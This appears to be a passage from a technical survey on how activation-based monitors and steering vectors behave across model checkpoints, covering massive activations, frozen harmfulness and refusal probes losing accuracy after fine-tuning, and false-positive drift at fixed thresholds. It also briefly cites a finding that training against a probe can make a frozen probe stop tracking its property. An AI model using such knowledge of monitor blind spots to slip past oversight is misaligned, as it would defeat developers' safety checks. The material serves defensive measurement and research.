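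The standardised score misses a rise in the trait that occurs on all text. If preference training makes a model more sycophantic everywhere, including on the neutral texts, subtracting the neutral mean removes the change the developer wants to find. Reporting the neutral mean separately, as a fraction of the norm, would show that something changed, but not whether the trait rose or the common component shifted. The developer would still have to test the model's behaviour.

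### Comparison at an equal side effect

For steering, researchers can avoid relying on norms by choosing the push that disturbs unrelated text equally at each checkpoint. Sadeghi and Becker measure the disturbance as

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

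They steer at six strengths, measure $K$ on 200 Wikipedia sentences, and estimate the steering effect at a chosen value of $K$. At low strengths, $K$ grows roughly with the square of the strength, so they interpolate in $\sqrt K$. For example, if two strengths give $K=0.01$ and $K=0.04$, with steering effects of 2 and 3, the estimated effect at $K=0.0225$ is 2.5. They choose the value of $K$ separately for each model and concept, but a comparison of checkpoints would need the same value for every checkpoint.

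Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that equal disturbance on neutral text may not mean equal disturbance on the task. The method can also hide a real increase in steerability. If steering makes flattering words more likely on neutral text too, that counts as a side effect, so a checkpoint that responds more strongly would reach the permitted $K$ sooner and be steered less strongly.

### Massive activations

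In many models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. A common definition counts a coordinate as a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median for that token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that they occur at fixed coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. They occur at only a few tokens, typically the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. They are connected to attention sinks. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head puts its weight on a token with little content, which is called the sink. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes the large values at these tokens as fixed biases that stay nearly constant through most middle layers.

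Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed, and no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one run. Within one run, the three coordinates that were largest at the end had held the top ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Checkpoints of one run therefore usually share their massive coordinates, but the sizes of the activations keep changing. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that massive activations in the early and late layers of Pythia models grew for the first 60,000 steps and then declined.

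*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation in each of 27 checkpoints. It ranged from 122 in one Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. In Ling-mini, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. In Qwen2.5, the base and instruction-tuned versions had nearly the same maximum at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but at 32 billion it fell from 30,848 in the base version to 22,144 in the instruction-tuned version. The maximum can change without any change in the typical norm.

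Massive activations distort cosines between activations. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared norm grew from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at the end of training. If two sink tokens have the same massive values and norm but are otherwise unrelated, their cosine equals this share, so it would rise from 0.55 to 0.99 even if their other coordinates became no more similar.

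They also distort average norms. If 99 tokens have a norm of 50 and the first token has a norm of 5,000, the mean is 99.5. A steering push set to 10% of that mean would be about 20% of an ordinary token's norm. If the first token's norm then doubled, the push would grow by half even though the other tokens had not changed. Leaving out the first token or using the median avoids this. Even on ordinary tokens, the norm can overstate how much large coordinates matter. McClendon and colleagues found that, in a small model, the learned weights in the normalisation step were 0.65–0.84 for the eight largest coordinates, compared with a median of about 1.25. Something similar may explain why Sadeghi and Becker used strengths ten times smaller for Gemma, even after scaling them to its much larger norm.

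Comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suffer too. The standard measure of an SAE's quality is the share of activation variance it reconstructs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of that variance along one axis, which is easy to reconstruct. If this axis holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the axis}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

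Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main axis. If the main axis's share of the variance, $w_1$, rose from 0.90 to 0.99 between checkpoints while the error outside the axis stayed at 20%, the overall error would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the later SAE would seem ten times better.

The dominant axis also makes individual features hard to compare. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random seed, and ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. These SAEs limit how many features can be active at once but not how strongly, so many different combinations can reconstruct the dominant axis equally well. Two checkpoints could therefore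 appear to have different important features when only the SAE's random seed differs.

Removing the axis before training the SAE and adding it back to the output raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Dropping the first token is simpler but less reliable. It reduced the axis's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

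## Experiments that freeze a probe and update the model

An old probe can give wrong results on a new checkpoint if the coordinates change, the relevant information moves to a different layer or the activations grow. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these changes by updating the model and retesting the same probe. Duan did this with two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and twelve routine updates.

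The probes monitored four properties of a prompt. One detected harmful requests, and another detected personal information. The third, the refusal monitor, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound dangerous, so its labels indicate whether a model should refuse, not whether it does. The fourth distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts generated from templates. Each monitor had up to 1,000 prompts, with 30% held out for testing. Duan fitted logistic probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, at six layers from 4 to 24, and trained five probes per layer on different random subsets of the training prompts.

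Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run. The others were fine-tunes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

The adapters had rank 16, so adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix meant training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on removing personal information from text. Each was tested both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. For the twelfth update, Duan used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

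Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe is one cell. Three quantization methods had no public Gemma version, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell was eligible if the probe's AUROC on the original model was at least 0.75, and all of them were. A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as an operational failure.

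### Quantization and fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
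| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all quantization methods, 1.9% of cells had a big drop. For any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, that rate stayed below 7%, while the rate for every kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35%.

The number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence. The five probes at a layer share most of their training prompts, and a merged adapter gives nearly the same model as a separate one. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model. Duan also compared safety adapters trained with three random seeds, and their median changes in AUROC differed by up to 0.024. The comparison rules out one unusual adapter as the cause of the drop, but a difference of 0.024 is more than half the typical LoRA drop. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but not by enough to explain the gap between quantization and fine-tuning.

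The difference between QLoRA and LoRA is less certain. The QLoRA figure comes only from safety training, while the LoRA figure averages safety training with two other kinds, so the training data may account for some of the difference.

Duan suggests that quantization does less harm than fine-tuning because quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them. This is plausible, but the benchmark did not match the two kinds of update by how far they moved the activations, so it cannot show that a very light fine-tune would do more harm than quantization.

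### Differences between monitors

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of each monitor's cells are for quantized models, and these cells seldom failed. Among the cells for fine-tuned models, 82–86% had a big drop with the personal-information probes, compared with at most 12% with the refusal probes.

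Part of this spread arises because AUROC is compressed near its ceiling. If the scores are normally distributed, a 0.05 drop in AUROC requires a 19% loss of separation ($d'$) for a probe that starts at 0.848, but a 35% loss for one that starts at 0.993. The ranking would probably be the same under $d'$, since the median changes correspond to $d'$ losses of about 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal.

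Duan offers two explanations for why the personal-information probes are fragile. Personal information is a narrow property that may lie along directions with little variance, and some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles it. The second explanation cannot fully explain the fragility, because in a smaller test with three updates, only one of them aimed at privacy, these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under every update. Safety training left the refusal probes fairly stable, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe associated with it.

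### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

Duan refitted probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the information was lost or had only moved. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the property was still linearly readable in most of these cells, though the worst cells may have recovered much less.

Duan then tried to repair the old probes without new labels. For each model, update and layer, Duan fitted an alignment map on unlabelled prompts to convert the new activations back to the old coordinates. Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the scores much worse, so the alignment maps had captured a real correspondence between the two models.

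The criterion for a repair was lenient, since the probe only had to regain at least half of the lost AUROC or score above 0.70. A probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovers to 0.90 passes, even though it is still 0.05 below its starting point, which the benchmark counts as a big drop. The second condition is even weaker, because about two-thirds of the LoRA cells with a big drop in the main benchmark scored at least 0.70 without any repair.

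The typical repair far exceeded this criterion. Personal-information probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861 (0.855 before the update), and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958 (0.951 before). These figures summarise whole monitors, so individual cells may have recovered less.

Duan had prepared more demanding repairs, starting with recalibration of the scores, and reports that no cell needed them. Using AUROC as the measure nearly guarantees this result for recalibration, because the usual methods rescale scores without changing their order and so cannot raise AUROC. A probe that needed only recalibration would have counted as healthy.

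### Predicting failures before re-testing

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the monitor, the type of update, the layer, the probe's original score and the geometry of the original activations. The comparison was with lookup tables, which predict the average change in similar cells. In each test, the predictors had to rank cells from a category missing from their training data. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes:

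| Category left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of update | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The target, set in advance, was an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests. Three tests showed an improvement that large, though the one for monitors only barely did. The fourth test, which left out a model, fell short, and it is the test that matters most to a developer with a new model. The benchmark had only two models, so in that test the predictor had to learn from one and generalise to the other.

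The first two tests may also be easier than they look. When Duan left out a separate LoRA adapter, the merged version of that adapter stayed in the training data, and the two versions had nearly identical failures. Merged LoRA counted as a different family, so the merged version also stayed in when Duan left out the whole LoRA family. A predictor trained on the merged version could do well on both tests without being able to generalize to unfamiliar kinds of training.

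Even so, the ranking could save work. When only 30% of the probes could be re-tested, choosing those with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than other ways of choosing did. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, but warns against using them as a substitute for testing.

### Replications with other adapters

The benchmark covers two small models, and one of its four monitors is synthetic. Duan gives the rank of the adapters but not how long they trained, so the results may not hold for longer or heavier training.

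Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B using XSTest, the same prompt set as the refusal monitor. Quantization lowered average AUROC by at most 0.3 points out of 100 in the 7B model and by 2.3 to 3.6 points in the 3B model, mostly at one layer. Fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 refusal examples lowered it by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

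These results support the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning but cast doubt on the stability of the refusal monitor, whose median drop in the original benchmark was half a point. A few layers with large drops can raise the average over layers well above the median, and the training examples also differed. Bakker and Louizos also trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same kind of data, and QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA.

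They also tested a probe designed to keep working after the model is updated. It represents each prompt by the angles between that prompt's activation and the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts. When the probe used angles from six layers joined together, fine-tuning lowered its score by 3.3 to 4.2 points in the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 in the larger. But with a single layer, the angle-based probe did worse than an ordinary one in the larger model. The improvement may therefore come largely from using six layers, which the ordinary probes did not do.

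A third study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), found much less damage from LoRA. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on one general dataset and two safety datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps. Over the nine runs, the median AUROC of their frozen harmfulness probes fell by only about 0.009, and no run met the criteria for a big drop or an operational failure. The error in the probe's false-positive rate was largest after 25 steps on all three datasets, so longer training did not do more harm. Shire and Kim could not tell whether the model, data, task or amount of training explained the difference from the earlier results.

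### Larger models and full post-training

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested frozen probes after full post-training rather than after training a small adapter. The study used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples from its R1 model. The mean-difference direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base model's probe worked almost as well as before, or slightly better. Its AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

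The size of the rotation makes this less surprising. A 35-degree rotation alone would preserve 82% of the separation, and the reasoning models kept 88–98%. The probes may also survive training because they rely partly on alarming words in the prompt, which training does not change. On the second set, a classifier given only the text came within 0.03 AUROC of the probe for one model, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

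Shire and Kim found a similar result across 16 updates between public checkpoints of up to 9 billion parameters. These included updates from base models to chat models and between successive stages of post-training. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across 18 comparisons.

Differences in method may explain why small adapters harmed probes more in Duan's benchmark than full post-training did here. Duan used only the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, just before the reply starts, where fine-tuning on replies may change activations most. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim over the whole prompt. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token for one set of updates, one AUROC fell by 0.048, almost a big drop, although they also reselected the layer. Duan also counted failures at six fixed layers, while the other two studies chose layers where the probes worked well.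 At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

The same training method can change a model by very different amounts. Tsatsos excluded checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, too similar to show whether a probe still works after a model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a much larger effect over a long reinforcement-learning run. The accuracy of their frozen probe, which reads which task a prompt assigned to which person, fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached only 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Either the assignment had become harder to read with a linear probe, or the refitted probe needed more data.

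Newly fitted probes still seem able to detect truth after full post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new truth probes to OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and these made fewer errors on the post-trained checkpoints than on the base models, regardless of how many labels the probes had. But a map fitted without labels may not fully restore an old probe's performance. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study, *Fighting the Drift*, that reused probes throughout the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the drop in probe performance appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Alignment maps often reversed much of this drop, but sometimes they left the probe much worse than a refitted one, or even worse than it was without repair.

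None of these studies followed a frozen safety probe through months of continued training. Dingeto's probes, which failed within 1,500 steps, came from much smaller models.

### Thresholds that fail while AUROC holds

A monitor with a fixed threshold can fail even if AUROC hardly changes. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old checkpoint, then kept it for the updated model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 comparisons. It rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, in the update from the Mistral-7B base model to a chat model, although AUROC fell by only 0.0058. If benign scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase.

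The opposite failure occurred between two versions of the Mistral chat model. The probe's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

To explain these changes, Shire and Kim adjusted the old benign scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Adjusting only the mean did so in 73%, so the spread of the scores also matters.

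Nine of the ten large increases came from updates to base models. In eight of these nine tests, Shire and Kim gave both models raw text, even if the new model was a chat model, which normally reads a chat format. In the ninth, the base model read raw text and the new model read a chat format. The input format may have caused part of the shift. Later stages of post-training, such as the step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, changed the false-positive rate by at most 22%.

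Alignment maps did not reliably fix the thresholds. In all 27 tests, maps fitted by ridge regression preserved AUROC but left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target. Procrustes maps left it that far off in 13 of the tests. Shire and Kim got better results with a simpler repair. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold from the prompts' scores. This required no new labels and brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in their first group.

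Choosing a new threshold does not restore the probe's detection rate. On the updated Mistral model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The developer still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure that loss.

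## Frozen probes and re-extracted directions as two measurements

Developers keep a monitor's probe frozen because replacing it takes work. A researcher studying how a trait changed during training can either keep the old direction or extract a new one at every checkpoint. The two procedures measure different things, so they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### What a frozen direction measures

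A frozen direction measures movement along the old axis. Let $v$ be the old mean-difference direction, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta\mu'$ the difference between the class means at the new checkpoint. The gap between the classes along the old direction is then

$$v\cdot\Delta\mu'=\lVert\Delta\mu'\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new mean differences. Suppose the gap was 4 before training, and the new mean difference has length 3 and a cosine of 0.8 with the old one. The frozen gap is 2.4. This 40% fall combines a 25% loss of length with a 20% loss from the turn, but the frozen score alone gives only the total. The length can also shrink for an uninteresting reason, such as smaller activations throughout the model.

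When researchers score a model's own replies, the score can change because the trait changed or because its encoding did. Scoring the same fixed texts with both checkpoints helps separate the two. Suppose blunt texts average 2 on the old direction, sycophantic texts average 8, and the old model's replies average 5, halfway between them. After training, the same texts average 2 and 5, and the new model's replies average 3.5. The raw score has fallen by 30%, but the replies are still halfway between the two sets, so the fall comes from the encoding. This reasoning assumes that the model encodes sycophancy in its own replies much as it does in text it reads.

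### What a refitted probe measures

A refitted probe tests whether a linear classifier can still separate the classes. Its score is the same whether the representation stayed fixed or rotated by 90 degrees.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks and found that how much the models forgot earlier tasks depended heavily on the measure. The models' own output layers often showed severe forgetting, while new probes fitted to the models' activations showed almost none. A third measure, based on how well activations cluster by class and using no classifier, fell in between because it detected changes that the new probes had compensated for.

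Kim and colleagues then retrained only the output layer. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together for training methods designed to preserve old tasks, and about three quarters of it for plain sequential fine-tuning. The output layers were not frozen probes, because they had continued to train along with the models, but the result supports the same distinction between whether a property can still be read from a model and whether an existing probe still reads it correctly.

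A fall in the refitted score needs a control, because the fitting procedure could have become less reliable. In the experiment that trained Pythia-160M to keep 64 chosen words readable, Dingeto later removed that objective. After 2,000 steps without it, the refitted probes' AUROC for those words had fallen to about 0.80, close to the 0.78 of a model never trained with it. For words outside the chosen set, which served as the control, AUROC stayed at about 0.80 throughout. The fitting procedure therefore still worked, and the loss was specific to the chosen words.

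### What a re-extracted direction measures

A re-extracted persona vector depends on the text as well as the model, because each checkpoint writes its own continuations.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a second model to label the continuations their checkpoints generated. It sorted those used to extract the evil vector into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, including harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure (sadism). It labelled the sycophantic ones for validating emotions, accepting a questionable premise, and avoiding direct comment on a problematic view (indirectness). The mix of labels was broadly stable across checkpoints, but in Olmo 3 sadism became more common early in pretraining and indirectness declined throughout. In Apertus-8B, sadism also became more common, but indirectness did not show the same decline.

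The researchers link these changes to the turning of the vectors. The link does not establish whether the model encoded evil differently or merely wrote more sadistic examples of it. To find out, a researcher could run the old checkpoint's continuations through the new one. If $v_M(R)$ is the vector from model $M$ reading the texts $R$, the total change from the old model $O$ to the new model $N$ is

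$$v_N(R_N)-v_O(R_O)=\big[v_N(R_O)-v_O(R_O)\big]+\big[v_N(R_N)-v_N(R_O)\big].$$

Only the model changes in the first bracket, and only the text changes in the second. Running the new texts through the old model gives another split, which may differ from this one, so it is best to report both.

A model with fixed weights can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran one fine-tuned Gemma model twice on 256 harmless prompts, with the same hardware, software and numerical precision. On 18 of them (7%), the model refused in one run and complied in the other. Any method that sorts prompts by the model's response would build its direction from slightly different groups of prompts in each run.

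### Four possible outcomes

A frozen and a refitted probe, tested on the same labelled texts, can give four combinations of results:

| Frozen score | Refitted score | Explanations left open | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The representation is unchanged; it turned too little to affect the score; or both probes rely on surface cues in the text | Measure the angle, and test on texts without the cues |
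| Falls | Holds | The representation rotated or shifted; the old probe relied on a cue that disappeared; or the new probe reads a related property | Apply the new probe to the old checkpoint, and test on texts that separate related properties |
| Falls | Falls | The signal weakened; it moved to another layer; it is no longer linear; or there are too few labels for refitting | Repeat at other layers and with more labels |
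| Holds | Falls | The refit went wrong, through too few labels, a poor penalty or noisy labels | Fix the refit before interpreting anything |

The last row holds because the frozen probe is itself a linear probe on the new checkpoint, so the best possible linear probe cannot do worse. If the refitted probe scores clearly lower on the same test texts, the fitting failed to find a probe as good as the frozen one.

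Researchers should decide in advance how far a probe's AUROC can fall between checkpoints and still count as "holding." With 150 test texts per class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018, so a fall of 0.02 is weak evidence of a real change unless both checkpoints are tested on the same texts, which cancels some of the error.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a probe's score is used as a training target, the frozen probe can stop tracking the property while a newly trained probe still detects it.

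### A reinforcement-learning series in which both scores fell

The accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen task-assignment probe dropped at each checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714, in the reinforcement-learning run described earlier, in which an Olmo 3 7B model learned to write code. When the probe was refitted, its accuracy fell less steadily, from 0.864 to 0.792.

The refitted probe loses 0.072, and the frozen probe loses a further 0.078. Ravulapalli and Chadha take this difference to show that a fixed probe becomes less compatible with later checkpoints. In their view, it does not justify attributing the 0.072 to lost information and the 0.078 to rotation.

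Simple arithmetic supports their caution. A probe with a separation $d'$ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.921. If training rotates the representation by 60 degrees and halves the separation, the frozen probe falls to 0.638 and the refitted one to 0.760. Subtraction attributes 0.161 of the drop to lost separation and 0.122 to rotation. But rotation alone would also have lowered the AUROC by 0.161, so the apparent share of each cause depends on which one the researcher removes first.

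The refitted accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the information left, because it depends on the number of training examples and on what a linear classifier can express. Ravulapalli and Chadha make this point about another of their tests, which trained probes on only 20 examples per class. Conversely, the refitted probe may use a cue that the original did not, in which case 0.792 overstates how much of the old encoding remains.

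The other part of the accuracy loss doesn't have to come from rotation either. The probe chooses among many tasks by comparing scores, each with its own offset. If training shifts all activations by the same amount, some scores rise relative to others, and accuracy can fall without any rotation.

The fall in the refitted score may not generalise either. In a separate test on this kind of training, with ten assignments per prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, but a refitted probe showed no clear trend. This discrepancy is hard to investigate because the paper's public release does not include the raw measurements for the post-training results.

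### How estimation noise imitates drift

As described earlier, sampling noise lowers the cosine between two estimates of the same direction. Suppose two estimates each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction $v$. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

$$u_1=0.9\,v+0.436\,e_1,\qquad u_2=0.9\,v+0.436\,e_2 ,$$

where the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular to $v$. Their cosine is

$$u_1\cdot u_2=0.81+0.19\,(e_1\cdot e_2).$$

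Suppose two estimates of the same direction are each 26 degrees from the true direction. If their errors are independent, the errors are perpendicular to each other on average, so the expected cosine between the estimates is 0.81, which corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. If the estimates came from successive checkpoints, a researcher could report a 36-degree rotation in a model that had not changed.

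Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured this noise for refusal directions. They repeatedly drew 32 prompts that a model should refuse and 32 ordinary ones, and took the difference between their mean activations. They also compared other groups of prompts. The cosines in Gemma-2-9B were:

| Directions compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Samples of 32 + 32 from the same source or category | 0.956–0.990 |
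| Samples of 32 + 32 against a direction from about 20,000 prompts | 0.96 (lowest of 100: 0.90) |
| Repeated estimates, refused harmful minus answered harmless prompts | 0.92 |
| Repeated estimates, refused harmless minus answered harmless prompts | 0.77 |
| Directions from the large pool against one from another dataset, XSTest | 0.70 |

The value of 0.92 matches the argument above, since estimates with a cosine of 0.96 to the truth should give $0.96^2\approx0.92$. The highest values in the first row are probably too optimistic because some categories had few prompts. Hate speech had 50, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 14.

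These figures give a noise floor, the cosine to expect when nothing has changed. The floor depends on the contrast, so a cosine of 0.77 between two checkpoints would be unremarkable for mistaken refusals of harmless prompts but would suggest real movement for refusals of harmful ones. The last row shows that changing the dataset between extractions can make the direction appear to turn by about 46 degrees. None of these values should serve as a universal floor, because another trait, layer or sample size could give a different one.

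Researchers who record brain activity face the same problem. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a standard method, which splits the measurements in half, computes the correlation $r$ between the halves, and applies the Spearman–Brown correction:

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

The correction estimates how well two full-size datasets would agree. The same formula works with cosines for directions with independent errors. If two halves of the texts give directions with a cosine of 0.85, two full-size estimates should have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other and about 0.96 with the true direction.

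To compare checkpoints, the researcher can extract a direction from each half, $A$ and $B$, at the old checkpoint ($u$) and at the new one ($w$), and then compute

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\cos(u_A,w_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(u_A,u_B)\,\cos(w_A,w_B)}} .$$

Suppose the directions from the two halves of the texts have a cosine of 0.85 at the old checkpoint and 0.80 at the new one, and the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.66. The corrected cosine is 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees rather than 49. The old and new directions in the numerator should come from different halves, because directions from the same texts share some of their errors. In the example with cosines of 0.9, errors with a cosine of 0.5 would raise the result from 0.81 to 0.905 and hide some real drift. A single split can be misleading, so the researcher should average over many. If the cosine between halves is very low, the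 correction divides by a small, uncertain number, and the only remedy is to collect more texts.

Noise can also create an apparent trend. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study, early checkpoints generally produced fewer usable continuations than later ones. Suppose a late checkpoint has 90 continuations per class and an early one has 30. If the noise in the late vector has a tenth of the true difference's squared length, the noise in the early vector has three tenths. Even if the true direction never changed, two late vectors would have a cosine of 0.91, and an early and a late vector would have a cosine of 0.84. The vector would seem to settle during training only because the sample grew.

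### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

A developer can separate most of these explanations with one fixed set of labelled texts. The extraction code and the rule for choosing the layer should also stay the same. At each new checkpoint, the developer would record:

1. **The frozen score.** This includes the old probe's AUROC and, for a working monitor, its detection and false-positive rates at the existing threshold.
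2. **The refitted score.** The new probe uses the same training and test texts as the old one. A second property that training should not have affected serves as a control.
3. **The shift of the class means.** The developer projects both means onto the old direction and reports their midpoint and the gap between them, in units of the spread within each class. If only the midpoint moved, a new threshold may be enough.
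4. **The angle against the noise floor.** The corrected cosine gives the angle, and repeated splits show how uncertain it is.
5. **Every direction at every checkpoint.** This produces a grid with a row for each direction and a column for each checkpoint.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used part of such a grid. It trained probes to predict benchmark performance from seven pretraining checkpoints of Apertus-8B and tested them on later ones. The probe from step 400,000 still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Probes that add a LoRA adapter to the model transferred worse between checkpoints of Olmo 3, and in one case AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

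Testing new probes on old checkpoints can rule out a simple rotation of the encoding. Suppose an old probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 on the old checkpoint to 0.70 on the new one, while the new probe scores 0.88 on both. The encoding that the new probe uses was already present in the old checkpoint, so the old probe probably relied on an extra cue that training removed. If training had simply rotated the encoding, the new probe would also do badly on the old checkpoint.

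### The cost in labels and the simpler choices

The amount of work depends mainly on what the labels describe. If they describe fixed texts, such as whether a prompt is harmful, the developer can use one set for every checkpoint. A thousand texts would allow 600 for fitting (two halves of 300), 100 for choosing settings and 300 for testing. The control property needs its own labels, unless they can be generated automatically, as they can for the presence of a word. The grid needs no further labels and little computation. For ten checkpoints, the developer runs the texts through each model once, saves the activations and calculates 100 scores.

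If the labels describe the model's own replies, each checkpoint needs a new set of 1,000, so ten checkpoints need 10,000 labels. A judge model makes labelling at this scale practical, but its errors may change with the style of the replies. Replaying old replies through new checkpoints avoids most of the labelling, but it cannot show how the new model behaves.

Developers can answer many questions without the whole protocol. A developer who only wants to know whether an installed monitor still works can check the frozen score, and 300 labelled test texts may be enough. Testing a monitor that must keep false alarms near 1% requires more harmless texts, because 150 would produce only one or two false alarms. The refitted score doesn't affect the decision unless the frozen score falls.

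A refitted probe is enough to establish whether a property is readable at a given checkpoint. For example, a researcher who asks when a model first represents a distinction can refit the probe at each checkpoint, because the direction does not need to stay the same. Such a study can support claims about readability over time, but not about whether a direction persists.

Re-extraction alone makes sense when the aim is to steer the new checkpoint, since the test is whether the new vector works. It can also require few prompts. When Joad and colleagues used up to 128 refusal prompts instead of 32, refusal rates under steering changed by at most four percentage points. But their steering was strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, so this test was unlikely to reveal a difference.

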